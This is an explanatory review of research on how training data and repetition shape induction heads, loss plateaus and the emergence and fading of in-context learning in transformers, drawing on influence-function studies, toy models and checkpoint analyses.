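Chen and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the inputs to a weight matrix as independent of the gradients at its output, so two small tables can replace the large one. For the query and key matrices of that head, the large table would have 9.7 billion entries, whereas the two small ones have about 600,000 together. The independence assumption often gives the wrong amount of curvature, so EK-FAC keeps the directions it implies but re-estimates the curvature along each one from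 real gradients.

Chen and colleagues handle the query and key matrices together because attention depends on their product. They handle the value and output matrices separately and add the three results.

The scores may be inaccurate, partly because the formula assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, and a model in its first 2,000 updates has not. Bae, Lin and colleagues note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that influence functions also don't account for a training algorithm's tendency to favour some solutions over others. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that standard influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing samples, even in simple models, when the number of parameters is close to or greater than the number of samples. Limiting the calculation to one head also leaves out indirect effects, such as a document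 that strengthens the previous-token head on which the induction head relies. This is why retraining matters, as it tests whether the ranking is useful even if the individual scores are wrong.

### Removing and duplicating the top tenth

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models of four sizes from scratch, using the official settings but saving checkpoints more often. They scored every sample (a 2,048-token chunk of text) in the chosen stretch of training instead of a random selection, in case a few rare documents had a large effect. Each update uses 1,024 samples.

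| Model size | Updates covered | Samples scored | Samples duplicated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8% |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 12.2% |

The paper describes these interventions as affecting at most 10% of samples, but the duplication run at 160 million parameters slightly exceeds that limit. The deletion run at that size removed 80,000 samples, or 9.8%.

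In the deletion runs, Chen and colleagues kept the model from learning from the top samples without changing the number of updates. In the duplication runs, they inserted an extra copy of the top samples at one point in training. For the smallest model, this was at update 900, shortly before the samples were due to appear. In control runs, they deleted or inserted equal numbers of random samples.

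Deleting the top samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, while deleting random ones made almost no difference. Duplicating the top samples made the heads form sooner than inserting random samples did. The same tests worked for previous-token heads, with samples ranked separately for those heads.

The paper plots its main results as curves and gives few numbers for the size of these effects. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head lost 0.26 from its induction score and stopped behaving as an induction head, while other heads seemed to take over its role. An ordinary run at that size had an induction score of 0.508 at the end of the period studied. Chen and colleagues mention the head that lost 0.26 because it was unusual, so that figure is a poor guide to the typical effect.

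In the two larger models, the score also dropped early in the duplication runs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads formed sooner, since the score fluctuates and can dip after its peak even in ordinary training. Their explanation is plausible, but a sudden block of 100,000 unusual samples might also have disturbed training for a while.

The timing in the smallest model is also hard to reconcile with the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted. That model's induction score rose steeply between updates 1,200 and 2,000, or about 2.5 to 4.2 billion tokens, while the law gives about 390 updates for Pythia's batch and context sizes. Aoyama and colleagues used no model smaller than 50 million parameters, so the law may not apply to smaller ones.

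### XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated letters

The samples with the highest scores look like text that a careful developer would filter out:

- an XML file of colour settings, in which long blocks of encoded data are almost identical from one colour to the next
- a mathematics question in LaTeX, a typesetting language, with the same commands in nearly every sentence
- rows from a database of Romanian university courses, each repeating the same coordinates and a very long web link
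- program code that reuses a variable name, and assembly code full of long scrambled labels
- the letters "Aczg" over and over, followed by a long run of the letter A

These examples come from the top 0.1% of samples, so the rest of the selected tenth is probably less extreme.

Encoded data and scrambled labels resemble the random tokens of the prefix-matching test, since copying predicts a repeated block almost perfectly and little else helps to predict it. This probably explains why such text favours induction heads so strongly, although the earlier test with inserted word pairs suggests that repeated pairs are only part of the explanation.

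The method might also favour such text because the probe consists of repeated random tokens. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that attribution based on single test examples can favour similar syntax over similar meaning. This bias matters less than usual for a head that copies regardless of meaning, and the retraining runs show that the selected text does affect the heads.

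In the duplication test, the selected documents appeared one extra time, and so did the random documents in the control run. Duplication alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two runs. The selected documents differ from the random ones in their content, including the repetition inside them. The test isn't evidence that showing a model the same document many times promotes induction heads, so it is compatible with the damage that Hernandez and colleagues found at around a hundred repeats. It also doesn't show what would happen if the XML file appeared a hundred times.

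The influential samples were largely the same for different induction heads. Chen and colleagues compared the three strongest induction heads in the smallest model with three other heads, and found much more overlap among the induction heads. They also took the 100,000 samples chosen for one head and scored them for every head in the model. Scores for most non-induction heads were roughly ten times lower, so these samples were not equally influential throughout the model.

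### Why the heads form even after deletion

In most runs, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues had deleted the top samples, duplicated them or left them alone. The interventions mainly changed how quickly the heads formed.

This is partly because the top 10% of samples account for only about half of all positive influence. On average, each has about nine times the influence of a sample outside that group, but deleting them leaves the other half of the influence in place. Copying helps a little in predicting almost any text that repeats a name or phrase, so the heads keep developing, but more slowly.

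Chen and colleagues also looked for decisive documents that might arrive just before the abrupt rise. They divided the training period into blocks of 100 updates and found influential samples spread evenly across them. They then replaced the influential samples in updates 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random ones, by more than three standard errors. In another run they masked a random 95% of samples, leaving only about 50 per update, and the induction score still rose noticeably.

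These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few special documents trigger induction heads. Even the selected tenth contains around 200 million tokens, and the heads can form without it. Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of ordinary text accumulates steadily until the heads appear abruptly. Muşat and colleagues show in a toy model how this can happen without a change in the data at that moment, because one part of the circuit has to grow before the next part becomes useful.

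### The change in in-context learning

When the interventions slowed or sped up induction heads, in-context learning moved in the same direction. Chen and colleagues measured it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by comparing the average loss over the first 50 tokens with the loss at the 500th:

$$\text{ICL score} = \overline{L}_{0:50} - L_{500}.$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but also says that a positive score means the model benefits from the longer context, which requires this order.)

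They attribute the measure to Olsson and colleagues, who started from the loss at the 50th token alone. The two versions can differ a lot. If the loss averages 6 nats over the first 50 tokens, but is 5.0 at the 50th and 4.6 at the 500th, the original measure gives 0.4 and the new one gives 1.4. Most of the 1.4 comes from having any context at all, such as the topic or the start of the sentence.

The change in the score probably still comes mainly from copying. Wikipedia articles repeat names and technical terms, and a model with stronger induction heads predicts those repeats better. Şahin and colleagues found that the jump in the original measure disappeared once they left out tokens that copying could predict. Repeating this calculation on the retrained models would show whether anything besides copying had improved.

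Chen and colleagues call the result direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but accept that they can't rule out other causes. The intervention changed the documents, and so affected the heads only indirectly. Highly repetitive documents could improve any mechanism that uses distant context, so the heads and the score could rise together without one causing the other. There is strong evidence that these documents affect both, but weaker evidence that the heads produce the whole change in the score.

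### What Chen and colleagues tested at 1 and 7 billion parameters

All the main retraining tests used models with at most 160 million parameters, because training larger models repeatedly would have taken too much computing. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues computed influence scores and inspected the highest-scoring samples. Scoring took 80 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, or its equivalent, for the smaller model and 384 hours for the larger, compared with about 47 hours for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Scoring is therefore feasible at this size, but it is unknown whether deleting the top samples would delay induction heads in these models.

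The top samples for the larger models included alphabetical word lists, numbered television episodes, monthly figures and fragments of web-page code. One repeated "chewable tablets" several times, with the drug's name spelled slightly differently each time. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from a more abstract kind of repetition, in which the structure recurs but the exact tokens vary. But the OLMo-2 and Pythia models trained on different data, so a few examples can't show whether model size is responsible.

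### Synthetic documents that speed up induction heads

If structure matters more than meaning, artificial documents with the right structure should also work. To test this, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe the templates of the 2,000 most influential samples from the smallest Pythia model. This produced about 900 distinct templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short Python program for each template to generate new documents with the same layout but different contents.

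Chen and colleagues inserted these documents shortly before or during the rise in each model's induction score, and compared the score at the end of the period with a baseline:

| Model size | Synthetic samples | Baseline score | Score with synthetic samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
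| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

For the largest model, the synthetic documents equalled only about 1.2% of the samples in the period. Patterns taken from that model's own influential samples raised its score by just 2.6%, to 0.521. Running the calculation on a small model, which takes less compute, may therefore be enough to find useful patterns for a larger one, at least over this roughly elevenfold range of sizes.

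A more detailed comparison used 25 runs of the smallest model, varying the type of document, the number inserted and whether they were added all at once or spread over 500 updates. Synthetic documents worked better than real influential ones up to 50,000 samples, but real ones worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the synthetic documents ran out of variety, since they all came from the same set of patterns. Real documents also worked better when spread out than when added all at once.

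The scores in the table come from the end of a short period early in training, so they show that the heads developed faster, not necessarily that they are stronger in the finished model. Faster development may also have little benefit by itself. Sabry and Belz also added repetitive text early in training, and their models barely improved on standard benchmarks.

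## A small model in which both kinds of repetition speed up learning

Retraining tests can show that some documents make induction heads form sooner, but not why, because ordinary text contains too many regularities at once. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model learns faster when the relevant token repeats within a context, and when one particular token recurs across training. The second result seems to conflict with the damage that repeated passages do in language pretraining, so it matters how the speed-up works and how long it lasts.

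### One relevant token among many

The input is a sequence of $T$ tokens. Each token is a list of $d$ random numbers with variance $1/d$, which gives it an average squared length of 1. The target depends only on the last token:

$$y^* = W^* x_T,$$

where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix that the model has to discover. The other $T-1$ tokens are noise. The model must learn both where to attend and what to do with the token it finds there. The task is a variant of one from *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024), with the relevant token now always in the same place.

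The model has one attention score $a_t$ for each position and one output matrix $W$:

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t \, x_t.$$

Unlike a real attention head, it can't use the content of the tokens to decide where to attend.

Two settings control repetition:

- $B$ is the number of times the relevant token appears in the context, always at the same positions. Without repetition, $B = 1$.
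- $p$ is the probability that the relevant token is one special token, the same throughout training, instead of a fresh random one. The rest of the sequence is still random. Without repetition, $p = 0$.

The slides for *The emergence of sparse attention* illustrate both kinds of repetition with names. "Harry Potter" recurs within a chapter, and it appears more often than "Sirius Black" across the whole series.

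### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

Attention starts out uniform and $W$ starts at zero. From there, two numbers are enough to track the whole model. The first, $w$, measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$, and it reaches $\sqrt{d}$ when they are equal. The second, $\Delta a$, is the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others. The attention on the relevant token is then

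$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}},$$

which is $1/T$ at the start. Let $g$ stand for how far the output still falls short on the relevant token, and $h$ for the noise from the other tokens:

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{d}-\alpha w}{d}, \qquad h = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w}{d(T-1)}.$$

With no repetition and very small training steps, $w$ and $\Delta a$ change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \alpha g - (1-\alpha)h, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,w\,(g+h).$$

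At first, $w = 0$ and the second rate is zero, because the output is zero wherever the model attends. $w$ grows slowly, because the relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of the mixture that reaches $W$. Once $w$ is above zero, attending to the right token lowers the loss, so attention starts to shift towards it. This shift gives $W$ a clearer signal, and as $W$ improves, attention learns faster too, until the loss drops abruptly. The induction head that Muşat and colleagues analysed also forms from the output backwards.

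To estimate the length of the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues kept only the largest terms near the starting point:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1+\Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,T}.$$

The solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. Early on, $w$ is about $\lambda t$ and $\Delta a$ only about $(\lambda t)^2/2$, so attention lags behind. The loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lambda \sinh(2\lambda t)\right)$, and the time it takes to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is

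$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, the plateau grows as $T\sqrt{d}$. Doubling the context doubles it, and so does quadrupling the dimension.

The formula correctly predicts how the plateau's length scales with $T$ and $d$, but it overestimates the length itself. Zucchet and colleagues count the plateau as over when the loss has fallen by 80%. By that criterion, for $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, the formula gives about 18,000 units of training time, whereas the power law they fitted to their simulations, $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, gives about 5,600.

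The main reason is that the linear equations ignore how attention grows exponentially with its score. A slightly better approximation, which is not in the paper, uses $\alpha \approx e^{\Delta a}/T$ while attention is still small. The two rates become $\lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $\lambda w e^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$, and the time to the drop is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sqrt{d}\,T \approx 1.25\,\sqrt{d}\,T.$$

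For the same example this is about 5,100, close to the simulation results. The logarithm no longer appears, so it came from the linear approximation.

### Repeating the relevant token within a context

With $B$ copies, the relevant token starts with $B/T$ of the attention instead of $1/T$. Both $W$ and the attention scores receive a signal $B$ times as strong, so $\lambda$ becomes $B/(\sqrt{d}\,T)$ and the plateau becomes $B$ times shorter. In the example above, $B = 2$ shortens the plateau from about 5,600 to 2,800, the same as halving the context. The fitted exponent for $B$ was −0.99, close to the predicted −1.

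### Repeating one token across training

The second kind of repetition works less directly. An ordinary random token spreads its length over all $d$ directions, but the special token always points in the same one. With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, the relevant token's average squared component is $0.5 + 0.5/64 \approx 0.51$ along the special direction and $0.5/64 \approx 0.008$ along any other. At first, $W$ therefore learns the special direction about 65 times as fast as any other.

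This also helps with tokens that never repeat, because every sequence uses the same attention scores. Once $W$ can handle the special token, attending to the last position lowers the loss on half of the training sequences, so attention shifts there. In sequences without the special token, the fresh token at that position then makes up almost all of the input to $W$, up from $1/T$, so the loss on these sequences falls sooner.

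Tracking the special direction separately requires a third variable, but the analysis is otherwise the same. The plateau becomes shorter by a factor of

$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}.$$

For $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, this is $\sqrt{16 + 0.25} \approx 4.03$, so the plateau is about a quarter as long. The table lists values from the two formulas for $d = 64$.

| Repetition | Speed-up factor | Length of plateau, compared with no repetition |
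|---|---|---|
| $B = 2$ | 2.0 | 50% |
| $B = 4$ | 4.0 | 25% |
| $p = 0.01$ | 1.0 | 100% |
| $p = 0.1$ | 1.2 | 83% |
| $p = 0.2$ | 1.8 | 56% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 4.0 | 25% |

A special token that appears in 1% of sequences barely speeds up learning. The speed-up also depends on having very few special tokens. Zucchet and colleagues used only one in this task, but their calculation extends to several that are equally common and point in unrelated directions. If ten of them shared the same half of the sequences, the plateau would be only about a third shorter. With 64, there would be no speed-up, because the repeats would cover every direction equally.

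The model trained with repetition is ahead for a while and then falls behind. After the drop, attention is no longer the obstacle and the task becomes ordinary linear regression. Half of the sequences now contain a token that the model has already learned, so the other directions improve about half as fast as they would without repetition. The model doesn't overfit, because the same $W^*$ is correct for the special token and for fresh ones, but more realistic models could overfit.

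### Two-layer transformers on the same task

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with two layers and four heads per layer, leaving out only layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers. The position of the relevant token now changed from sequence to sequence, and an extra input feature marked it. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The plateau followed

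$$0.76\; d^{1.29}\; T^{0.80}\; B^{-0.80}.$$

Doubling $B$ shortens this plateau by 43% instead of 50%. Dimension matters much more than in the toy model, since doubling $d$ makes the plateau about 2.4 times as long instead of 1.4 times.

Much of the change comes from the training algorithm. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but these transformers were trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and is the usual choice for language models. On a transformer with one layer and one head, Adam was up to almost a hundred times faster than plain gradient descent and lowered the exponent for $T$ from 1.07 to 0.57. The task also matters. When the relevant token stayed in one place, the exponent for $T$ fell from 0.58 to 0.29, so a longer context delayed learning much less.

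For repetition across training, no power law fitted the transformer results well. A larger $p$ still shortened the plateau, and more so at higher dimensions, as the theory predicts. But how fast the loss fell after the plateau varied greatly with $p$, so Zucchet and colleagues had to use a higher loss threshold to mark the plateau's end than in their other runs. They also tuned the learning rate separately. The result shows that repetition makes these models start improving sooner, but it doesn't establish that they finish learning sooner.

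### Recalling a pair from the context

The next task is closer to language because its usual solution is an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to give the second. For example, the answer to "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, Z" is "Y". Every sequence has new pairings, so the model can't memorise them.

Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and recorded when accuracy reached 5%. This took a number of steps proportional to

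$$N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs makes learning take almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because an induction head needs two sparse attention patterns, and a longer context dilutes the signal for both. Muşat and colleagues derived an exponent of 2 for a similar task on just those grounds, which supports the suggestion. In one run without repetition, the third layer learned to link each token to its partner and the fourth learned to find the right pair. Both patterns sharpened at about the same time, as accuracy rose.

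Here $B$ is the average number of times the queried token appears as the first of a pair, and $p$ is the probability that the query comes from a small set of two favoured tokens. In tests on sequences without repetition, repeats within the context made learning up to about four times as fast, and repeats across training made it up to about twice as fast. The larger speedup from repeats within the context fits the power law, in which the number of pairs matters far more than the vocabulary size.

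Too much repetition led the models to learn strategies that don't generalise. If "Z Y" appears three times in a context, a model can answer correctly by choosing the most frequent second token, without matching "Z". This strategy fails when every pair appears once. Some runs with heavy repetition did well on their training data and badly on the test, then began to recover late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the recovery to the few unrepeated sequences remaining in the training data.

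### Is attention the bottleneck in language models too?

According to the theory, the model learns the right attention pattern last, so supplying that pattern from outside should end the plateau early. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports such an effect in a small transformer with one layer and one head. Attention began to improve before the loss dropped, and biasing attention towards or away from the right pattern changed the length of the plateau.

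Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tried this in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They took the last checkpoint that could not continue a repeated sequence of numbers and the first one that could. They then replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with the later one's in the 16 heads where this helped most, which closed most of the performance gap. Two of the heads with the largest effect had changed from nearly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns.

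This fits the toy model well. Better attention can only help if the rest of the network can already use the information, and the toy model learns in that order. The evidence is limited, though, because Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt at a time and chose the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt. The checkpoints were also up to 1,000 steps apart, so the test can't show what happened in between.

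Repetition might speed up learning for a reason that has little to do with attention. In *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), small networks, including some with no attention, often learned faster from a small data set than from a large one. In one task, each example had 20 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the network had to tell whether the product of six chosen inputs was positive or negative. A network learned this in 1,500 steps from about 16,000 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps when trained on all of the roughly one million possible examples. Each step used the whole data set, so both runs repeated every example once per step.

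Training first on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the labels didn't need to be correct. Liu and colleagues explain that the first layer of a two-layer network learns slowly while the second layer's weights are tiny, and that chance patterns in a small data set make those weights grow faster. Better starting weights or separate learning rates for each layer reduced the advantage of small data sets and sometimes removed it.

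In both accounts, a slow-growing part of the network delays another part, and repetition makes the slow part grow sooner. The accounts differ on whether the repeated example has to teach something correct. Giving the special token a random target during a short first phase of training on Zucchet and colleagues' task would test this.

### How language pretraining differs

The theory makes several assumptions to simplify the mathematics, such as very small training steps, long contexts and weights that start at zero. A simulation that relaxed some of these assumptions, with random starting weights, a context of 256 tokens and random batches of 32 examples, still followed the predicted curves closely.

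The differences in what repeats are harder to dismiss. In the toy task, the special token always appears among fresh noise, so the model can use it only by attending to the right position. When a software licence is duplicated, its whole context repeats too. A language model can then predict the next word from associations with any of the surrounding words, so it doesn't have to learn an attention pattern that is useful elsewhere. The recall task is even less like duplication, since only the queried token repeats and its answer changes each time.

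The toy model also needs more concentrated repetition than Hernandez and colleagues used. Its learning speeds up noticeably only when one token appears in a tenth or more of all sequences. When Hernandez and colleagues gave a tenth of training to repeated text, they spread it over a pool of millions of tokens, and the toy model's speed-up disappears long before the repeats are that varied. Liu and colleagues don't expect to see their effect directly in many real text datasets, partly because web text already contains so many duplicates. They think it is more likely in structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

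Learning the special token also has no downside for the toy model, because one matrix handles every token correctly. In a language model, memorising a licence uses weights that may not help with any other text. Zucchet and colleagues also measured mainly how soon rapid learning begins, so their results don't rule out that induction heads in a language model could form early and still end up weak. Testing this would require frequent checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of a training run with heavily repeated text.

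## When answers from context give way to answers stored in the weights

In some small tasks, a model first learns to copy the right answer from its context, but later goes back to relying on associations seen many times in training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) first reported this fading. The image-labelling experiment by Chan and colleagues (2022) missed the fading because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. The fading was surprising because copying was enough to solve the training task.

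In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a transformer small enough that they could examine its internal mechanisms.

### Two ways to find a label

The task uses drawings of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings in each. Every class keeps the same label throughout training. The model sees two labelled drawings and then has to label a third, the query. One of the labelled drawings always belongs to the query's class, so the model can either copy that drawing's label or learn the labels of all 12,800 classes.

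To test whether the model answers from context or from its weights, Singh and colleagues wrote prompts on which the two methods give different answers. Ordinary training sequences can't show which one the model uses, because both give the same answer. In this invented example, the labels in training were always 24 for α, 25 for β and 7 for γ, and the query is α.

| Test | Context | Copying from the context | Recalling the label | Recalling, but only among labels in the context |
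|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | α 24, β 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Swapped labels | α 25, β 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| No useful example | β 25, γ 7 | guess | 24 | guess |
| Right label, wrong drawing | β 24, γ 7 | guess | 24 | 24 |

Another test replaced the two labels with 0 and 1, so that stored associations were no help and only copying could work.

### From copying to a hybrid

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It trained on 32 sequences per update. In-context learning appeared early, and for a while the model's answers on the swapped-label test followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences (roughly 94,000 to 625,000 updates), the model showed signs of using both the context and the labels stored in its weights, and the balance shifted towards the stored labels. By the end, its answers on the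 test almost always followed the stored labels.

The model's final strategy is a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The model uses a stored association to choose a label, but the label has to be in the context. When the right label was in the context next to the wrong drawing, the model in the main run picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues also continued one run for 16 times as long and tested it on prompts with no useful example. It chose the right label out of 12,800 only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

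The shift from answering from context to answering from the weights took many repetitions. If all classes came up equally often, each had been the query about 230 times when the two methods began to overlap and about 1,560 times when the overlap ended.

### A second layer that serves both strategies

Both strategies finish in the same way, with a second-layer head attending to a label in the context and copying it to the output. They differ in what the first layer adds at each label:

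- **In-context learning:** first-layer heads at a label attend to the drawing just before it. The second layer can then find the label whose drawing matches the query, which makes it an induction head.
- **The hybrid:** first-layer heads at a label attend to the label itself. The second layer then finds the label that training has associated with the query. Singh and colleagues suspect that the first layer turns each label into a representation of a typical drawing from its class, but they could not confirm this directly.

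Combining layers from different checkpoints shows that the switch comes almost entirely from the first layer. Putting the second layer from the final checkpoint into earlier versions of the model hardly changed its behaviour after the initial plateau. The combined model still used in-context learning at the points in training where the original had. When the first layer came from one checkpoint and the rest from later ones, the model still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint.

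A model with only one layer can also learn the hybrid strategy, but in the two-layer model the second layer depended heavily on the first. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Singh and colleagues attribute this dependence to the circuit that the two strategies share.

### How the strategies help and hinder each other

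Sharing a layer can help in-context learning form. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that reassigned the labels in every context, so it could succeed only by copying a label from that context. Its performance stayed flat for a long time, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights from a completed ordinary training run.

Those weights came from a model that had used in-context learning earlier, which might explain why they helped. For a stricter test, Singh and colleagues trained another model only on prompts with the right label next to the wrong drawing, which copying can't solve. This model's second layer also made in-context learning possible, but only if they took it from a point between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. After that, the layer had probably become too specialised.

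The strategies also compete, because a first-layer head can't give most of its attention to both the previous drawing and the label itself. When Singh and colleagues switched the hybrid-only model to ordinary training data early, in-context learning appeared and then faded, but it never appeared when they made the switch later.

When Singh and colleagues stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never formed, but the hybrid developed at nearly the usual pace, so it doesn't need in-context learning to form first. They also retrained the model without the three first-layer heads that had supported in-context learning. In-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, so it did not depend on those heads having favourable starting weights.

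They summarise their account in a toy model with four vectors. Vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared parts, $a$ for the part that only in-context learning uses and $d$ for the part that only the hybrid uses. With $E_{\text{ICL}}$ and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ as the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \kappa\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which represents the competition in the first layer. The vector $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, so the hybrid takes longer to learn. Once in-context learning is perfect, $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is zero, but the loss still contains $\mu E_{\text{hybrid}}$. If $\mu$ is above zero, training can still lower the loss by building the hybrid, and the penalty then drives $a$ to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, training can't lower the loss any further, so in-context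 learning lasts.

### When in-context learning lasts

In the real task, $\mu$ stands for whatever makes copying slightly worse than the hybrid in the long run. Singh and colleagues suspected variation between drawings. To copy a label, the model has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid matches a drawing to a label that never changes. When they made the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query, in-context learning no longer faded.

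The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs. This is weaker evidence that in-context learning would last indefinitely, since it had not fully faded without the change either. Small models with MLPs can also behave less predictably. In one of them, with five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then came back.

The variety of the training data also affects whether a model answers from context or from its weights. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own table of probabilities for which of ten symbols follows which. The model could predict the next symbol by counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does, or by recognising the process and using a memorised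 table.

Models trained on fewer than about 94 processes memorised the tables without forming an induction head. Those trained on more formed an induction head first and memorised the tables later. The delay between the two grew as $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of processes, so it would be 25 times as long for 6,300 processes as for 3,500. Gibson and colleagues expect in-context learning to last when there are more than about 7,000 processes, because the model can't store that many tables. This threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a model would never memorise.

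The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms faster. Slowing the formation of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the model to memorise by telling it which process it was seeing raised the threshold tenfold. Here too the two strategies share a part, in this case the first layer, which attends to the previous symbol in both. The second layer changes from looking for matches to averaging over the whole sequence. Which part of the circuit stays the same therefore depends on the task.

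Longer contexts can favour in-context learning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic tasks with more and more worked examples per context. On bitwise and string operations, they came to depend on the examples instead of learning the rule, and did badly when the examples were misleading. On arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference.

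### Fading without competing circuits

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains the fading differently. In its task, each context contains examples of a linear rule, $y = \beta \cdot x$ plus noise, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Training uses a fixed set of rules, so the model gets the lowest training loss by working out which of them fits the examples. For a new rule, it has to do ordinary regression on the examples instead.

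Turnbull and Simon show that the regression is roughly a simplified version of the memorised solution. It uses the average and spread of the training rules but ignores finer details of their distribution. A model that learns simple functions first will therefore generalise before it memorises. On this view, in-context learning is a form of underfitting, and it fades as the model fits its training data more closely.

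The same rise and fall appeared in networks whose internal features stay fixed during training, so the fading doesn't require circuits to form and compete. In 12-layer transformers trained on sets of 256 rules, memorisation began later when the kurtosis of the rules was reduced. Kurtosis is a statistic that depends on how common extreme values are. When it was removed, the model kept generalising for the whole run. The number of rules stayed the same, so counting rules alone can't measure their variety.

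This explanation fits the character task less well. In that task, the hybrid developed almost as fast as usual when in-context learning was blocked, so the model did not have to generalise first. Turnbull and Simon also limit their analysis to linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Fading may have different causes in different tasks.

### Does in-context learning fade in language models?

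At least one clear case of this shift comes from natural language. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tracked MultiBERT, a set of models that learn to fill in missing words, over the course of training. It tested whether the models' internal states revealed a random token's part of speech from its position in the sentence. Accuracy peaked early and fell to chance by the end of training, as the models came to rely more on each word's identity.

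Simple copying doesn't fade in this way in the larger models that researchers have checked. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using checkpoints from 21 or 42 billion training tokens up to about 4 trillion. Both models copied a repeated label at every checkpoint.

In another test, a more advanced use of the context replaced copying. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud and asks for the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" began to affect the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's answer more than the closest example did.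 Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Stored answers can't help in this test because the endings change with every prompt. The results therefore show that the model's use of context improved, but not whether stored knowledge would override it.

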